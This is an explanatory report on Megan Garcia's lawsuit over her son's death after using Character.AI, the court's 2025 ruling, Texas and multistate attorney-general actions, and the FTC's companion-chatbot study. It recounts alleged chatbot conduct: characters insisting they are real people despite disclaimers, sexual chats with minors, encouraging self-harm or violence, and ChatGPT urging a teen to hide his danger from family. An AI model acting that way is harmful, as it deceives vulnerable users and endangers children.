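# Megan Garcia's lawsuit and the investigations of companion chatbots by state attorneys general and the FTC

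## Garcia's lawsuit and the powers of regulators, 2024 to May 2025

Megan Garcia is a lawyer and mother of three from Orlando, Florida. Her oldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at 14. He had been talking with AI characters on Character.AI since April 2023. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company that runs the platform, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), delivered to the Senate, she described herself as the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit of this kind against an AI company.

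Character.AI is a companion chatbot, an AI chatbot that talks like a friend, partner or confidant and invites an ongoing relationship. Within a year of Garcia's filing, state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, had begun to examine such products. How much her case influenced them is harder to establish than the timing suggests.

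### What Character.AI offered

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies in November 2021. Both had been engineers at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, an early large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text). They opened the Character.AI website to the public in September 2022 and later added a mobile app.

Users pick a character, such as a celebrity, a fictional figure, a tutor or a therapist, and chat with it much as they would with a person on a messaging app. They can also create their own characters by entering a name, description, greeting and sample dialogue. The service is free, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for faster replies and extra features. By October 2024 people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times.

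### What Garcia alleged

Lawyers from two advocacy groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) in the federal court in Orlando on October 22, 2024. Most of the complaint concerns design. It alleges that the company built its characters to pass for people. Three dots appear while a character "types", although the model has no need to type. Characters stammer and write "Uhm", and many say they are real people when a user asks. The lawyers argued that the technology requires none of this, and that the company chose it because users spend longer with a chatbot that seems human and give it more personal data. Garcia also alleged that characters began sexual exchanges with her son although he had mentioned his age in chats, and that one kept bringing up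 suicide after he had mentioned it.

Section 230, a federal provision, shields online services from most suits over what other people post, and Character.AI's users write the characters' descriptions and greetings. Garcia's lawyers therefore alleged that the company's own model produces everything after the greeting. They said that a creator could instruct a character not to behave sexually, and that in their tests the character behaved sexually anyway.

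Garcia alleged that the company told app stores its product was suitable for children 12 and over, and that it raised the rating to 17 only around July 2024, months after her son Sewell's death. The app did not check users' ages. She also alleged that parents had no way to know about the danger. Sewell's parents thought such AI products were a kind of creative game, and a therapist who saw him in late 2023 recommended less social media without knowing that he used Character.AI. Garcia said she would have acted on a proper warning.

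Her lawyers made many claims based on these facts. The main ones were strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, and breach of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for a defective product even if it took care. The deception claim rested on characters that pass for human and on unlicensed characters with labels such as "Psychologist".

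Google was a defendant because of its history with the founders. According to the complaint, Google had declined on safety grounds to release their chatbot, then supplied their new company with cloud computing from May 2023. In August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's model and hire both men back. Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google had also contributed money, staff and technology, and was therefore a co-creator. They made this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that they believed it but could not yet prove it.

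Garcia asked for damages, and for a good deal else. As Insurance Journal (2025) reported, she wanted the court to order warnings that the platform is unsuitable for minors. Her lawyers also set out further remedies in ascending order of severity:

- a full account of how the company had collected and used data from users under 18
- labels on any such data in future, open to outside scrutiny
- limits on using it, including to train models
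- filters against self-harm content, and the removal of models that repeatedly produce it
- compliance with any court order to delete models built on improperly obtained data, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement

That list looks more like a regulator's order than a bereaved parent's claim for compensation, and Garcia's lawyers seem to have intended this. They wrote that she sought to hold the companies responsible for her son's death and, "more importantly," to protect other children.

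### The order of May 2025

The defendants moved to dismiss the case in January 2025, after Garcia had filed a new version of her complaint that AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes as "slightly amended". Judge Anne Conway heard argument in April and ruled in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which she signed on May 20 and the court filed the next day. A judge deciding such a motion must take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

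She let almost everything proceed. The table gives the main objections that the defendants raised to each claim, and her answer.

| Claim | Defendants' objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Character.AI is a service, and its output is expression | Survived, for defects in the app itself |
| Negligence | They had no special relationship with Sewell, so no duty to prevent a suicide | Survived: releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
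| Failure to warn | Garcia did not allege a habit of monitoring her son's technology or reading warnings | Survived: the law does not require her to plead one |
| Negligence per se, for breach of a Florida law on simulating sexual activity online before a child under 16 | The complaint describes no simulated sexual activity | Survived: both sides had offered only bare assertions |
| Deceptive and unfair practices | No deception harmed Sewell | Survived: Garcia alleged that he believed the characters were real |
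| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got premium features for his money | Survived: his personal data may have been worth more than he received |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous, and not aimed at Garcia | Dismissed |

The wrongful death claim, which depends on the others, went forward with them. Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally. Conway postponed ruling on that and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence.

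Whether Character.AI is a product was an obstacle for Garcia. Soon after she sued, Privacy World, a law firm's blog, warned that the question might prove difficult for her because courts disagree about whether software is a product. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. They have rejected suits that blamed violence on video games or suicide on Dungeons & Dragons, and the defendants relied on those decisions. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a person struck by a Lyft driver sued the ride-hailing company, claiming that its app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the alleged defect lay in the app and not in any idea it conveyed. Conway applied the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia complains of things like missing age checks, missing reporting tools and characters with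 human mannerisms, but not so far as she complains of the ideas in the chats.

That line is easy to draw for an age check but much harder to draw for the mannerisms, because a character's "Uhm" is itself text, and a company could remove it only by changing what the model writes. Conway did not have to decide how a jury would separate the two.

The defendants' main defence, and a serious one, was free speech. Character Technologies argued that Garcia's demands "would impose liability for expressive content" and violate the rights of millions of users (quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*). The First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as those who produce it, and the Supreme Court extended it to video games in 2011. Lawyers for the developers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report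 carried by the Free Speech Center.

Conway accepted that, although a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own, the company may assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller once challenged a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to an AI tool. Conway was therefore "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

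This ruling is narrower than either side made it sound. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by Garcia's counsel, says the judge concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires, but she left that question open. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from a free-speech group on the other side, calls her analysis "cursory". That seems too harsh for several pages on precedent, though it is fair to complain that a company must keep defending a suit while nobody knows whether the Constitution bars it. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* raises a more practical worry, that early wins like this one would bring many more suits, whether or not the plaintiffs eventually win them.

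Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app and was only an investor and supplier. Conway allowed two theories against it. The first is that Google made a component of the app, since Garcia alleged that the founders built the underlying model at Google and on its technology. Conway noted that mere resemblance to technology Google had already made public would not have been enough. The second is that Google aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of it. Conway pointed to alleged internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA and to computing services that Google had tailored to Character Technologies' needs. By contrast, Twitter had escaped liability in an earlier Supreme Court case over terrorist content partly because it offered everyone the same service.

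Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it gave other plaintiffs, and any state considering its own case, an example of how to plead that a chatbot's design caused harm.

### Private suits, states and the FTC

A private suit exists to compensate the person who brings it. It can also force disclosure, because each side must hand over relevant evidence, but that evidence may not reach the public. Garcia's lawyers obtained statements that her son had made in the minutes before his death. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to see them herself, because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. A private suit also ends when the parties agree to end it, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*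 (2026) reported that the parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026.

A state attorney general sues on behalf of the state and needs no injured client. In the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character Technologies, for example, the plaintiff is the Commonwealth of Kentucky. Attorneys general can demand documents before deciding whether to sue, and can ask a court for penalties and for an injunction that changes how the product works for everyone in their state. The penalties normally go to the state, so a family in Garcia's position may get nothing from a state's victory. Attorneys general work mostly with consumer protection and privacy laws, so they can bring almost the same deception claim as Garcia, but not her wrongful death claim.

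The FTC covers the whole country and can either study an industry or enforce the law against a particular company. To study an industry, it can issue 6(b) orders, which are compulsory demands for information with no specific law enforcement purpose. A study may cover many firms and still end with no remedy for anyone. For enforcement, the FTC relies on a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Florida courts give weight to federal readings of that ban when they apply the state law Garcia used, so her lawyers cited the FTC's September 2024 action against DoNotPay. That company sold an AI legal service without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer, and Garcia's lawyers compared the service to Character.AI's therapist chatbots.

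The FTC also enforces COPPA, the federal law on collecting personal data online from children under 13. The law would have done little for Garcia's son, who had just turned 14 when he started using the app.

### A test for influence

Garcia's lawsuit did not necessarily cause the regulatory actions that followed it. Attorneys general were already worried in September 2023, more than a year before she sued, when 54 of them signed a National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) letter about AI and the exploitation of children. Her lawyers quoted the letter at the start of the complaint, so the earliest influence that can be documented is the regulators' influence on the lawsuit.

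In December 2024 the same law firms filed a second suit against Character.AI, in Texas, over alleged harm to two other minors. An official who acted after that date might have been responding to either case, or to press coverage of both.

Garcia's allies have made larger claims. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that advised her lawyers, wrote in *Policy in Action* that her case had "sparked a national conversation", and that organisers of a NAAG-linked conference had invited the Center to share its insights. The invitation suggests one way the case could have reached attorneys general. But the account comes from a partner in the campaign, and an invitation to speak is weak evidence that anyone in the audience later acted on what they heard. In her own statement on filing, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive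 Practices*, Garcia spoke of warning families and holding the companies to account, but did not call for an investigation.

Each authority's own press releases, letters, orders and court filings are better evidence. If officials cited Garcia's suit, they knew of it and thought it worth mentioning, although they might have acted without it. If they cited a different case or an older concern, that explanation should come first. Investigators often publish very little about why they began, and if they gave no reason, the most anyone can fairly claim is that one event came after the other.

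## Texas's investigation and the letter from 44 attorneys general, December 2024 to August 2025

On December 12, 2024, seven weeks after Garcia sued, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that his office was investigating Character.AI and 14 other companies over children's privacy and safety. His press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI, Reddit, Instagram, Discord* (2024), named only three of the other 14, all social media services much older than Character.AI.

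Paxton's office described the background to the investigations almost entirely in terms of data. The Texas Attorney General presented them as a follow-up to his recent suit against TikTok and listed that year's other privacy cases, including a suit against General Motors over drivers' data and a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta over facial recognition. He did not mention any deaths, injured children or lawsuits by families. His only legal point about AI was that the two state laws he was enforcing "extend to how minors interact with AI products."

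### What the two laws require

The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act took effect in September 2024. The act, part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2023), requires a company to ask users' ages before they open an account. Most of the company's other duties apply to a "known minor", usually someone who registered as under 18 or whose parent has told the company they are. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, the company may collect only the data it needs to provide the service to that child. It may not share or sell the data, track the child's precise location or show the child targeted advertising. Parents who have proved their identity can control the child's settings, limit the child's time on the service, and see or delete the data.

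The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) sets notice and consent rules for personal data. Paxton's office called the rules for minors' data "strict".

A breach of the SCOPE Act counts as a deceptive trade practice, for which the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* set a maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation. The TDPSA maximum is $7,500, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.155* (2023). Under that act, the attorney general must give a company 30 days' written notice before suing. He may not sue if the company fixes the problem in that time and confirms in writing that it has, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.154*.

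If a company broke each law once for each of 1,000 Texas children (a hypothetical number) and fixed none of the violations, a court could impose penalties of at most $10 million under the SCOPE Act (1,000 × $10,000) and $7.5 million under the TDPSA (1,000 × $7,500). A parent can sue under the SCOPE Act for a declaration or an injunction, but not for damages.

Garcia's claims were mostly about how the company had designed its characters, and the SCOPE Act covers only some of that ground.

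| Garcia's allegation | Nearest duty in the SCOPE Act |
|---|---|
| The app did not check users' ages | Companies must ask for an age. They must verify it only if more than a third of what they knowingly publish is obscene or legally harmful to minors |
| Parents had no way to know about the danger | Parents can monitor and limit a known minor's time on the service |
| The company profited from her son's data | Companies may use a known minor's data only for the purpose for which they collected it |
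| Characters had sexual exchanges with her son, and one kept bringing up suicide | Companies must have a strategy to keep such content from known minors |
| Characters passed for real people | None |

A company could therefore obey every data rule in the Act while its characters still told children that they were human. The Act's duty to keep harmful content from minors, which includes detailed provisions on filters, keyword lists and human reviewers, is closer to Garcia's case, but Paxton's office did not mention it when announcing the investigation. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that judges had blocked parts of the Act as unconstitutionally vague.

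### The A.F. lawsuit

Three days before Paxton's announcement, two Texas mothers, identified in the case only as A.F. and A.R., sued the same defendants as Garcia in a federal court in eastern Texas. Garcia's lawyers represented them too. Bergman and Jain's *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) alleges that a character told A.F.'s 17-year-old son, J.F., that killing his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his time online. It also alleges that characters encouraged him to harm himself and turned him against his family and his church. A.R.'s 11-year-old daughter, B.R., allegedly started using the app at nine, after an older child showed it to her, and had sexual conversations with characters, which her mother did not know about until October 2024.

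Most of the claims are the same as Garcia's but brought under Texas law. The lawyers added a claim under COPPA because B.R. was young enough to be covered. The families also asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the company showed that it had fixed the defects. Google replied that it was a separate company from Character.AI and that user safety was "a top concern", Michigan Public (2024) reported. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle this case and others, according to Law360.

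A child can easily fall outside the SCOPE Act, as B.R.'s case shows. Her lawyers presumed that she had registered as older than she was. If so, her registration did not make her a known minor, and her mother could not correct the age on an account she did not know existed. Texas might answer that both children had allegedly told characters they were minors, and that telling a company's chatbot counts as telling the company. That argument seems reasonable, but it would be new.

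The company could also use the families' complaint against Texas. The SCOPE Act applies only to services that let users interact socially with one another and post content for others to see. Character.AI's users do publish characters for other people, but each conversation is between one person and a machine. In the complaint, Bergman and Jain insisted that Character.AI "is not a social media product" and does not work by exchanging other people's content. Without that argument, Section 230 would threaten their case. A judge who agreed with them might well doubt that the SCOPE Act covers the service.

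### Did either lawsuit move Texas?

Paxton's office cited neither Garcia's suit nor A.F.'s, so there is no direct evidence that either one prompted the announcement. If one did, it was more likely A.F.'s, which was three days old and concerned Texas children. The Center for Humane Technology (2024), which was advising the lawyers in both cases, also pointed to A.F.'s suit. In a statement published the same day as the announcement, the center's policy director, Camille Carlton, commended Paxton for "responding quickly" and referred to "the civil litigation filed this week".

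But three days is a short time to prepare investigations of 15 companies, and Texas had been building up its privacy enforcement all year. A more modest guess is that Paxton's office was already planning to investigate a group of social media companies, and that it added Character.AI to the list and named it in the headline because the company was in the news. Coverage of Garcia's case could have prompted that as easily as coverage of A.F.'s.

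Garcia may also have influenced Texas indirectly, by making the A.F. suit more likely. Bergman and Jain cited her case by name and credited the press attention it attracted with pushing the company to add safety features. Their complaint also has the case number of her Florida suit on its first page, apparently because they reused the earlier document. Doe (2025), a mother who was suing Character.AI and testified to the Senate anonymously, said that Garcia "gave me the courage to start my own court fight". This is good evidence that Garcia's example led another family to sue, but it doesn't show whether Paxton's office was paying attention to any of them.

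Character.AI's response was mild. A spokesperson told Futurism that the company was reviewing the announcement and took its users' safety "very seriously".

### Chatbots presented as therapists

Texas opened another investigation on August 18, 2025, that was much closer to Garcia's claims. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) said Paxton was investigating whether chatbot platforms, including Character.AI and Meta AI Studio (Meta's tool for making chatbots), had misleadingly marketed themselves as mental health tools. He sent the companies civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information.

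Paxton's office described two possible deceptions. The first was that chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals and invented credentials. The second was that chatbots promised confidentiality while the companies' terms of service allowed the companies to log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and algorithm development. The privacy claim looks easier to prove because an investigator can compare a chatbot's promise with the company's terms, whereas the claim about qualifications depends more on what users believed.

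eWeek's *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'* reported that the companies denied offering professional mental health services. Meta told Texas Scorecard that users see clear disclaimers that the answers come from AI, and that its models direct people to qualified professionals.

Character.AI strengthened its disclaimer after Garcia sued, but a character could still make it less effective by contradicting it. In their complaint, Bergman and Jain described a test in which a user asked a character about the new wording. The character insisted that it was "a real person" and suggested that the company might be testing the notice. Bergman and Jain also accused Character.AI, under Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, of deceiving Texans with characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Garcia had already made the equivalent claim in Florida.

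By August 2025 Texas was investigating whether chatbots that pose as licensed therapists deceive consumers, a question both sets of plaintiffs had already raised in court. Paxton's office again cited no lawsuit and mentioned only its existing SCOPE Act investigation of Character.AI. The resemblance suggests that the families' lawyers had identified a claim a state could use, but Texas may have arrived at it independently, since a consumer protection office could easily recognize the possible deception on its own.

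### What the Texas investigations have produced

Neither investigation appears to have led to a lawsuit against Character.AI or a settlement with it. Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names 41 states that went to court later that year over the sale of Character.AI's user data in its bankruptcy, and Texas is not among them.

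*Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists suits Paxton filed against other companies, including Netflix, Meta and Discord, within days of one another in May 2026. His December 2024 investigation had covered Discord and Meta's Instagram, so it may have contributed to some of these cases.

On October 23, 2026, Texas sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) quotes an allegation that ChatGPT "falsely represents itself as having human emotions and characteristics" to win users' trust and keep them engaged. Garcia made a very similar complaint about Character.AI. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) reported that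 Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation. The state also wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to appoint an evaluator who must approve new models.

It is unclear why Texas sued OpenAI and not Character Technologies, which it had been investigating for almost two years. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the same month, which would have made it a poor target for penalties. It may also have fixed any TDPSA violations within the 30 days, in which case the public might never have heard of them. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, pointed to politics, since Paxton was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI.

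Illinois and several other states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Texas has published no similar explanation of what prompted its investigation.

### The letter of August 25, 2025

A week after Paxton announced his investigation of therapist chatbots, attorneys general from 42 states and two territories sent a joint letter to AI companies through the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). Five of the 13 recipients were companion chatbot businesses: Character Technologies, Replika, Luka, Nomi AI and Chai AI. The letter also went to four of the world's largest technology companies (Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta) and to the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI.

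The letter was mainly about Meta, whose internal chatbot rules Reuters had recently reported on. According to the attorneys general, Meta had allowed its chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", including eight-year-olds. They wrote that they were "uniformly revolted" and that such conduct appeared to break their jurisdictions' criminal laws. Reuters had also found that the rules allowed false and demeaning content, but the attorneys general left that for another time. Many of them had already written to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexual material.

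The attorneys general gave one sentence to what appears to be Garcia's case, writing that a recent lawsuit "against Google" alleges that "a highly-sexualized chatbot steered a teenager toward suicide". They did not name Garcia, her son, or Character Technologies, the main defendant. The next sentence, about a Character.AI chatbot and a teenager's parents, clearly describes J.F.'s allegations. They called these "highly-visible examples with media-friendly hooks" and then discussed wider harms.

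The letter is better evidence of the case's influence than anything Texas published, because it shows that 44 attorneys general knew of the case and thought it worth using. But they used it as a supporting example, and the letter would have made almost the same argument without it. There might have been no letter that August if not for the reports about Meta. When the National Association of Attorneys General announced the letter, it credited "recent investigative reporting" and mentioned no lawsuit. The announcement named eight recipients, but Character Technologies was not one of them.

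The attorneys general used strong language in their letter but asked for very little. They told companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent" and gave them a rule, "Don't hurt kids." Their main threat was the closing line, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They did not ask for age checks, parental controls, documents or a reply by any date, and NAAG acknowledged that the letter "does not propose specific enforcement actions".

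It is hard to prove that a company acted "knowingly." Meta's case looks relatively simple, because a written rule that permits romantic roleplay with children shows what the company had decided to allow. But a company like Character Technologies can say that its model produced a harmful reply that nobody there wrote, approved or saw. A state would then need internal warnings, user complaints or test results to show that the company knew what its product was doing, and it might also have to show that the company knew the user was a child. Private plaintiffs have less to prove about what a company knew. For their negligence claims, Bergman and Jain pleaded that the defendants knew "or, by the exercise of reasonable care, should have known" of the danger, and their strict liability claims did not require them to show either.

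The word appears in a warning, not a statute, so it does not limit what the states can sue over. The letter may make knowledge easier to prove in future, because after August 2025 none of the 13 recipients could plausibly claim that nobody had told them about the risk to children.

Florida, Garcia's home state, and Kentucky signed the letter. Texas did not, and it does not seem to have said why. It had already issued compulsory demands to Meta and Character.AI, so it was hardly less interested than the states that signed.

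Neither Garcia nor her lawyers appear to have commented publicly on the letter or on either Texas investigation. The closest thing to a comment is the Center for Humane Technology's December 2024 statement. Three weeks after the letter, Garcia told the Senate that AI companies had "intentionally designed" their chatbots to hook children, with human mannerisms, constant validation and a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

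## The FTC's study of companion chatbots, from September 2025

On September 11, 2025, the FTC announced that it was demanding documents and replies from seven companies. The attorneys general had not asked for either in their August letter to AI companies, seventeen days earlier. The FTC wanted to know how the seven companies test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers.

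### How a 6(b) order works

The FTC used orders under Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. First, its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* authorized "any and all compulsory process" for a study of AI companions. Each company then received the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), which required answers within 45 days, sworn to by a company official. Within 14 days, the company had to tell the FTC which questions it could not answer fully and who held the missing information. Most questions went back to January 1, 2022, before Character.AI opened to the public.

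Tabor (2025), the FTC's secretary, offered each company a call by September 25 about the timing and format of its answers, and FTC staff were willing to discuss narrower searches.

The FTC can publish what it learns, but it promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. With some exceptions, it must also give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company has marked confidential. The FTC might therefore report, for example, that three of the companies had rejected a safety measure without naming them.

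In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2025) said the FTC would follow the study with separate, targeted investigations if the facts warranted them, and would act if those investigations showed that a company had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the companies' answers would help the FTC understand what consumers expect from chatbots, and so judge whether the companies' claims about them are false. For example, if a company had told parents that its app suited 12-year-olds when its own tests had found sexual chats with minors, the FTC would have initial grounds for a deception case.

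### What the FTC asked

The commissioners voted 3-0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta (which owns Instagram), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) noted that the commission had no Democratic members because President Trump had removed both earlier that year.

Of these, only Character Technologies is mainly a companion chatbot company. Chai AI, Nomi AI and Replika, which had all received the letter from the attorneys general, did not receive an order. The FTC could include a general assistant like ChatGPT because it defined an AI companion as any generative AI program that can simulate human communication, such as by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. Ferguson told MLex that the FTC chose the firms "very selectively" so that the study would not last forever.

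The FTC asked for separate answers about children under 13, teenagers and young adults. Its main questions were these:

| Subject | What each company had to provide |
|---|---|
| Revenue from engagement | Monthly revenue by age group, any link it had drawn between revenue and time spent chatting, and features likely to lengthen chats |
| Characters | How it reviews and approves characters, including those that users create, and the 100 most popular in each age group |
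| Testing | Its checks for harm before and after release, the safety measures it considered, and its reasons for rejecting any |
| Age limits | How it checks ages, and what it does when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child |
| Notice to users and parents | What it tells them about risks, data and parental controls, and what it told app stores about suitable ages |
| Conversation data | What it collects and infers from chats, how long it keeps the data, and who can see or buy it |

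Many of the FTC's questions correspond to Garcia's allegations, including those about age checks, app store ratings, characters presented as licensed professionals, and how each company decided whether to allow sexual conversations with minors. But the FTC had other sources for the last two. Newspapers had reported on sexual chats, and the American Psychological Association had complained to the FTC about chatbots that claim professional qualifications, as its representative Mitch Prinstein testified in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

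The companies' internal files may hold the most useful material for a future case. The FTC demanded users' complaints, with identifying details removed, and all documents about concerns employees had raised. The attorneys general had threatened companies that "knowingly" harm children, and records like these could show what a company knew. But under the confidentiality rules, states and families can't count on seeing them.

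Ortutay (2025), in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, reported that Character.AI said it looked forward to "collaborating with the FTC". The company pointed to its new version for under-18s and to the disclaimers in every chat. Meta declined to comment.

### Where the study came from

Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had been asking for a study for months. In a speech to privacy professionals on April 22, 2025, *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy* (Holyoak, 2025), she said briefly that the FTC should study new technologies that may affect children, "such as AI chatbots". She made the full case on June 4 at an FTC workshop on how technology companies compete for children's attention. That speech, *Protecting Children and Teens in the Attention Economy* (Holyoak, 2025), called specifically for a 6(b) report on chatbots that act as companions.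 It also cited a talk she gave in September 2024, five weeks before Garcia sued, in which she had suggested using the same power to study the AI market more generally.

Holyoak did not mention Garcia's case in either 2025 speech. In June she said that chatbots had reportedly influenced young users to harm themselves or others, and in her footnotes she cited two news stories about the Texas families' lawsuit against Character.AI. This connects Garcia indirectly to the study, since Garcia's example had encouraged Doe to sue, and Doe's story closely matches that of J.F.'s mother. But coverage of the Texas suit was only part of Holyoak's evidence, and she might have made the same argument without it.

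When the FTC issued the orders in September, Holyoak no longer cited the Texas suit. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Regarding Issuance of Section 6(b) Orders* (Holyoak, 2025) relies on two press reports, one about teenagers' sexual chats with AI and one about Meta's chatbots. She was also worried by reports that employees had warned their companies about the risks to young users. In the resolution, the commissioners referred only to "media reports" and named no case.

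Meador opened his statement with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26. They allege that ChatGPT, which Adam had used for homework, became his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Matthew Raine told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and had urged Adam not to let his family see how much danger he was in. According to a senator's summary of Raine's written testimony, the chatbot referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times but kept encouraging him when he ignored the referrals. Raine also accused OpenAI of cutting months of safety testing to one week so that it could release the model before its competitors.

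The Raines' case widened the issue because OpenAI did not sell ChatGPT mainly as a companion. It was also connected to Garcia's case through the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring her suit and had sued OpenAI on behalf of parents whose child had died.

Meador wrote that Adam's case was "not an outlier" and cited in a footnote an October 2024 New York Times article about Sewell Setzer's death and Garcia's lawsuit, along with an article about a Nomi chatbot. He did not name Garcia or her son in the main text. Meador voted for the study, and the footnote shows that he or his staff knew of Garcia's case and thought it relevant. The citation is weak evidence that the case influenced his vote, since he used it only to show that the Raines' experience was part of a pattern.

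The Raines' lawsuit probably did not start the study either. A letter from two California senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2025) cited a September 4 Bloomberg report that the FTC was planning to review chatbots. The Raines had sued only nine days earlier, and Holyoak had been calling for a study since April. Their case may have added urgency, but Holyoak's campaign and the press reports better explain why the FTC began the study. Garcia's suit had helped make companion chatbots a news story, but no commissioner credited her with prompting the study.

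### Garcia before the Senate

On September 16, five days after the FTC's announcement, Garcia testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Doe, Matthew Raine and two experts. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Josh Hawley, said he had invited the companies but that none had come.

Garcia accused Character Technologies and Google of designing chatbots to exploit teenagers' emotional weaknesses, and said they knew "exactly what they were doing". She pointed to podcast interviews in which Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, said he wanted to "launch as fast as we can" and that the product was meant to "replace your mom". The remark about mothers was evidently a joke, as she acknowledged at the hearing, and it proves little about design. The remark about launching fast is better evidence for her claim that the company put speed ahead of safety.

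Garcia also said at the hearing that the companies had the technology and research to add safeguards "but they chose not to." The companies' answers to the FTC's questions about rejected safety measures could show whether that is true. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why a company would let a chatbot send sexual messages to children, Garcia answered that it was "for engagement." The FTC's questions about revenue and time spent chatting are relevant to that explanation.

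In her written statement, Garcia asked Congress to:

- protect state product liability and consumer protection laws, so that people can hold AI companies and their investors liable
- stop companies from letting chatbots engage children with "romantic or sensual" output
- require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols
- ensure that companies cannot use trade secrecy to keep parents from their own children's data
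- make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI
- continue its investigations into the industry's business practices and incentives

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, she went further when senators questioned her, saying that chatbots in their current form were not safe for children and that companies should verify users' ages to keep out everyone under 18. She also opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

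Garcia did not mention the FTC study in her written statement or at the hearing. She asked Congress for more investigations. She also said Congress should force companies to release their research, because "they know what these companies are doing, we don't." The study would meet that request only in part, because the FTC could make companies hand over their research, but the public might see only a summary that did not identify the companies.

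The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, called the study "a welcome step" but said it was "unfortunate" that companies had already sold these products to children without basic safety features. It said the suit against Character.AI had raised public awareness of the harms, but did not claim that the suit had led to the study. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the study "urgently needed."

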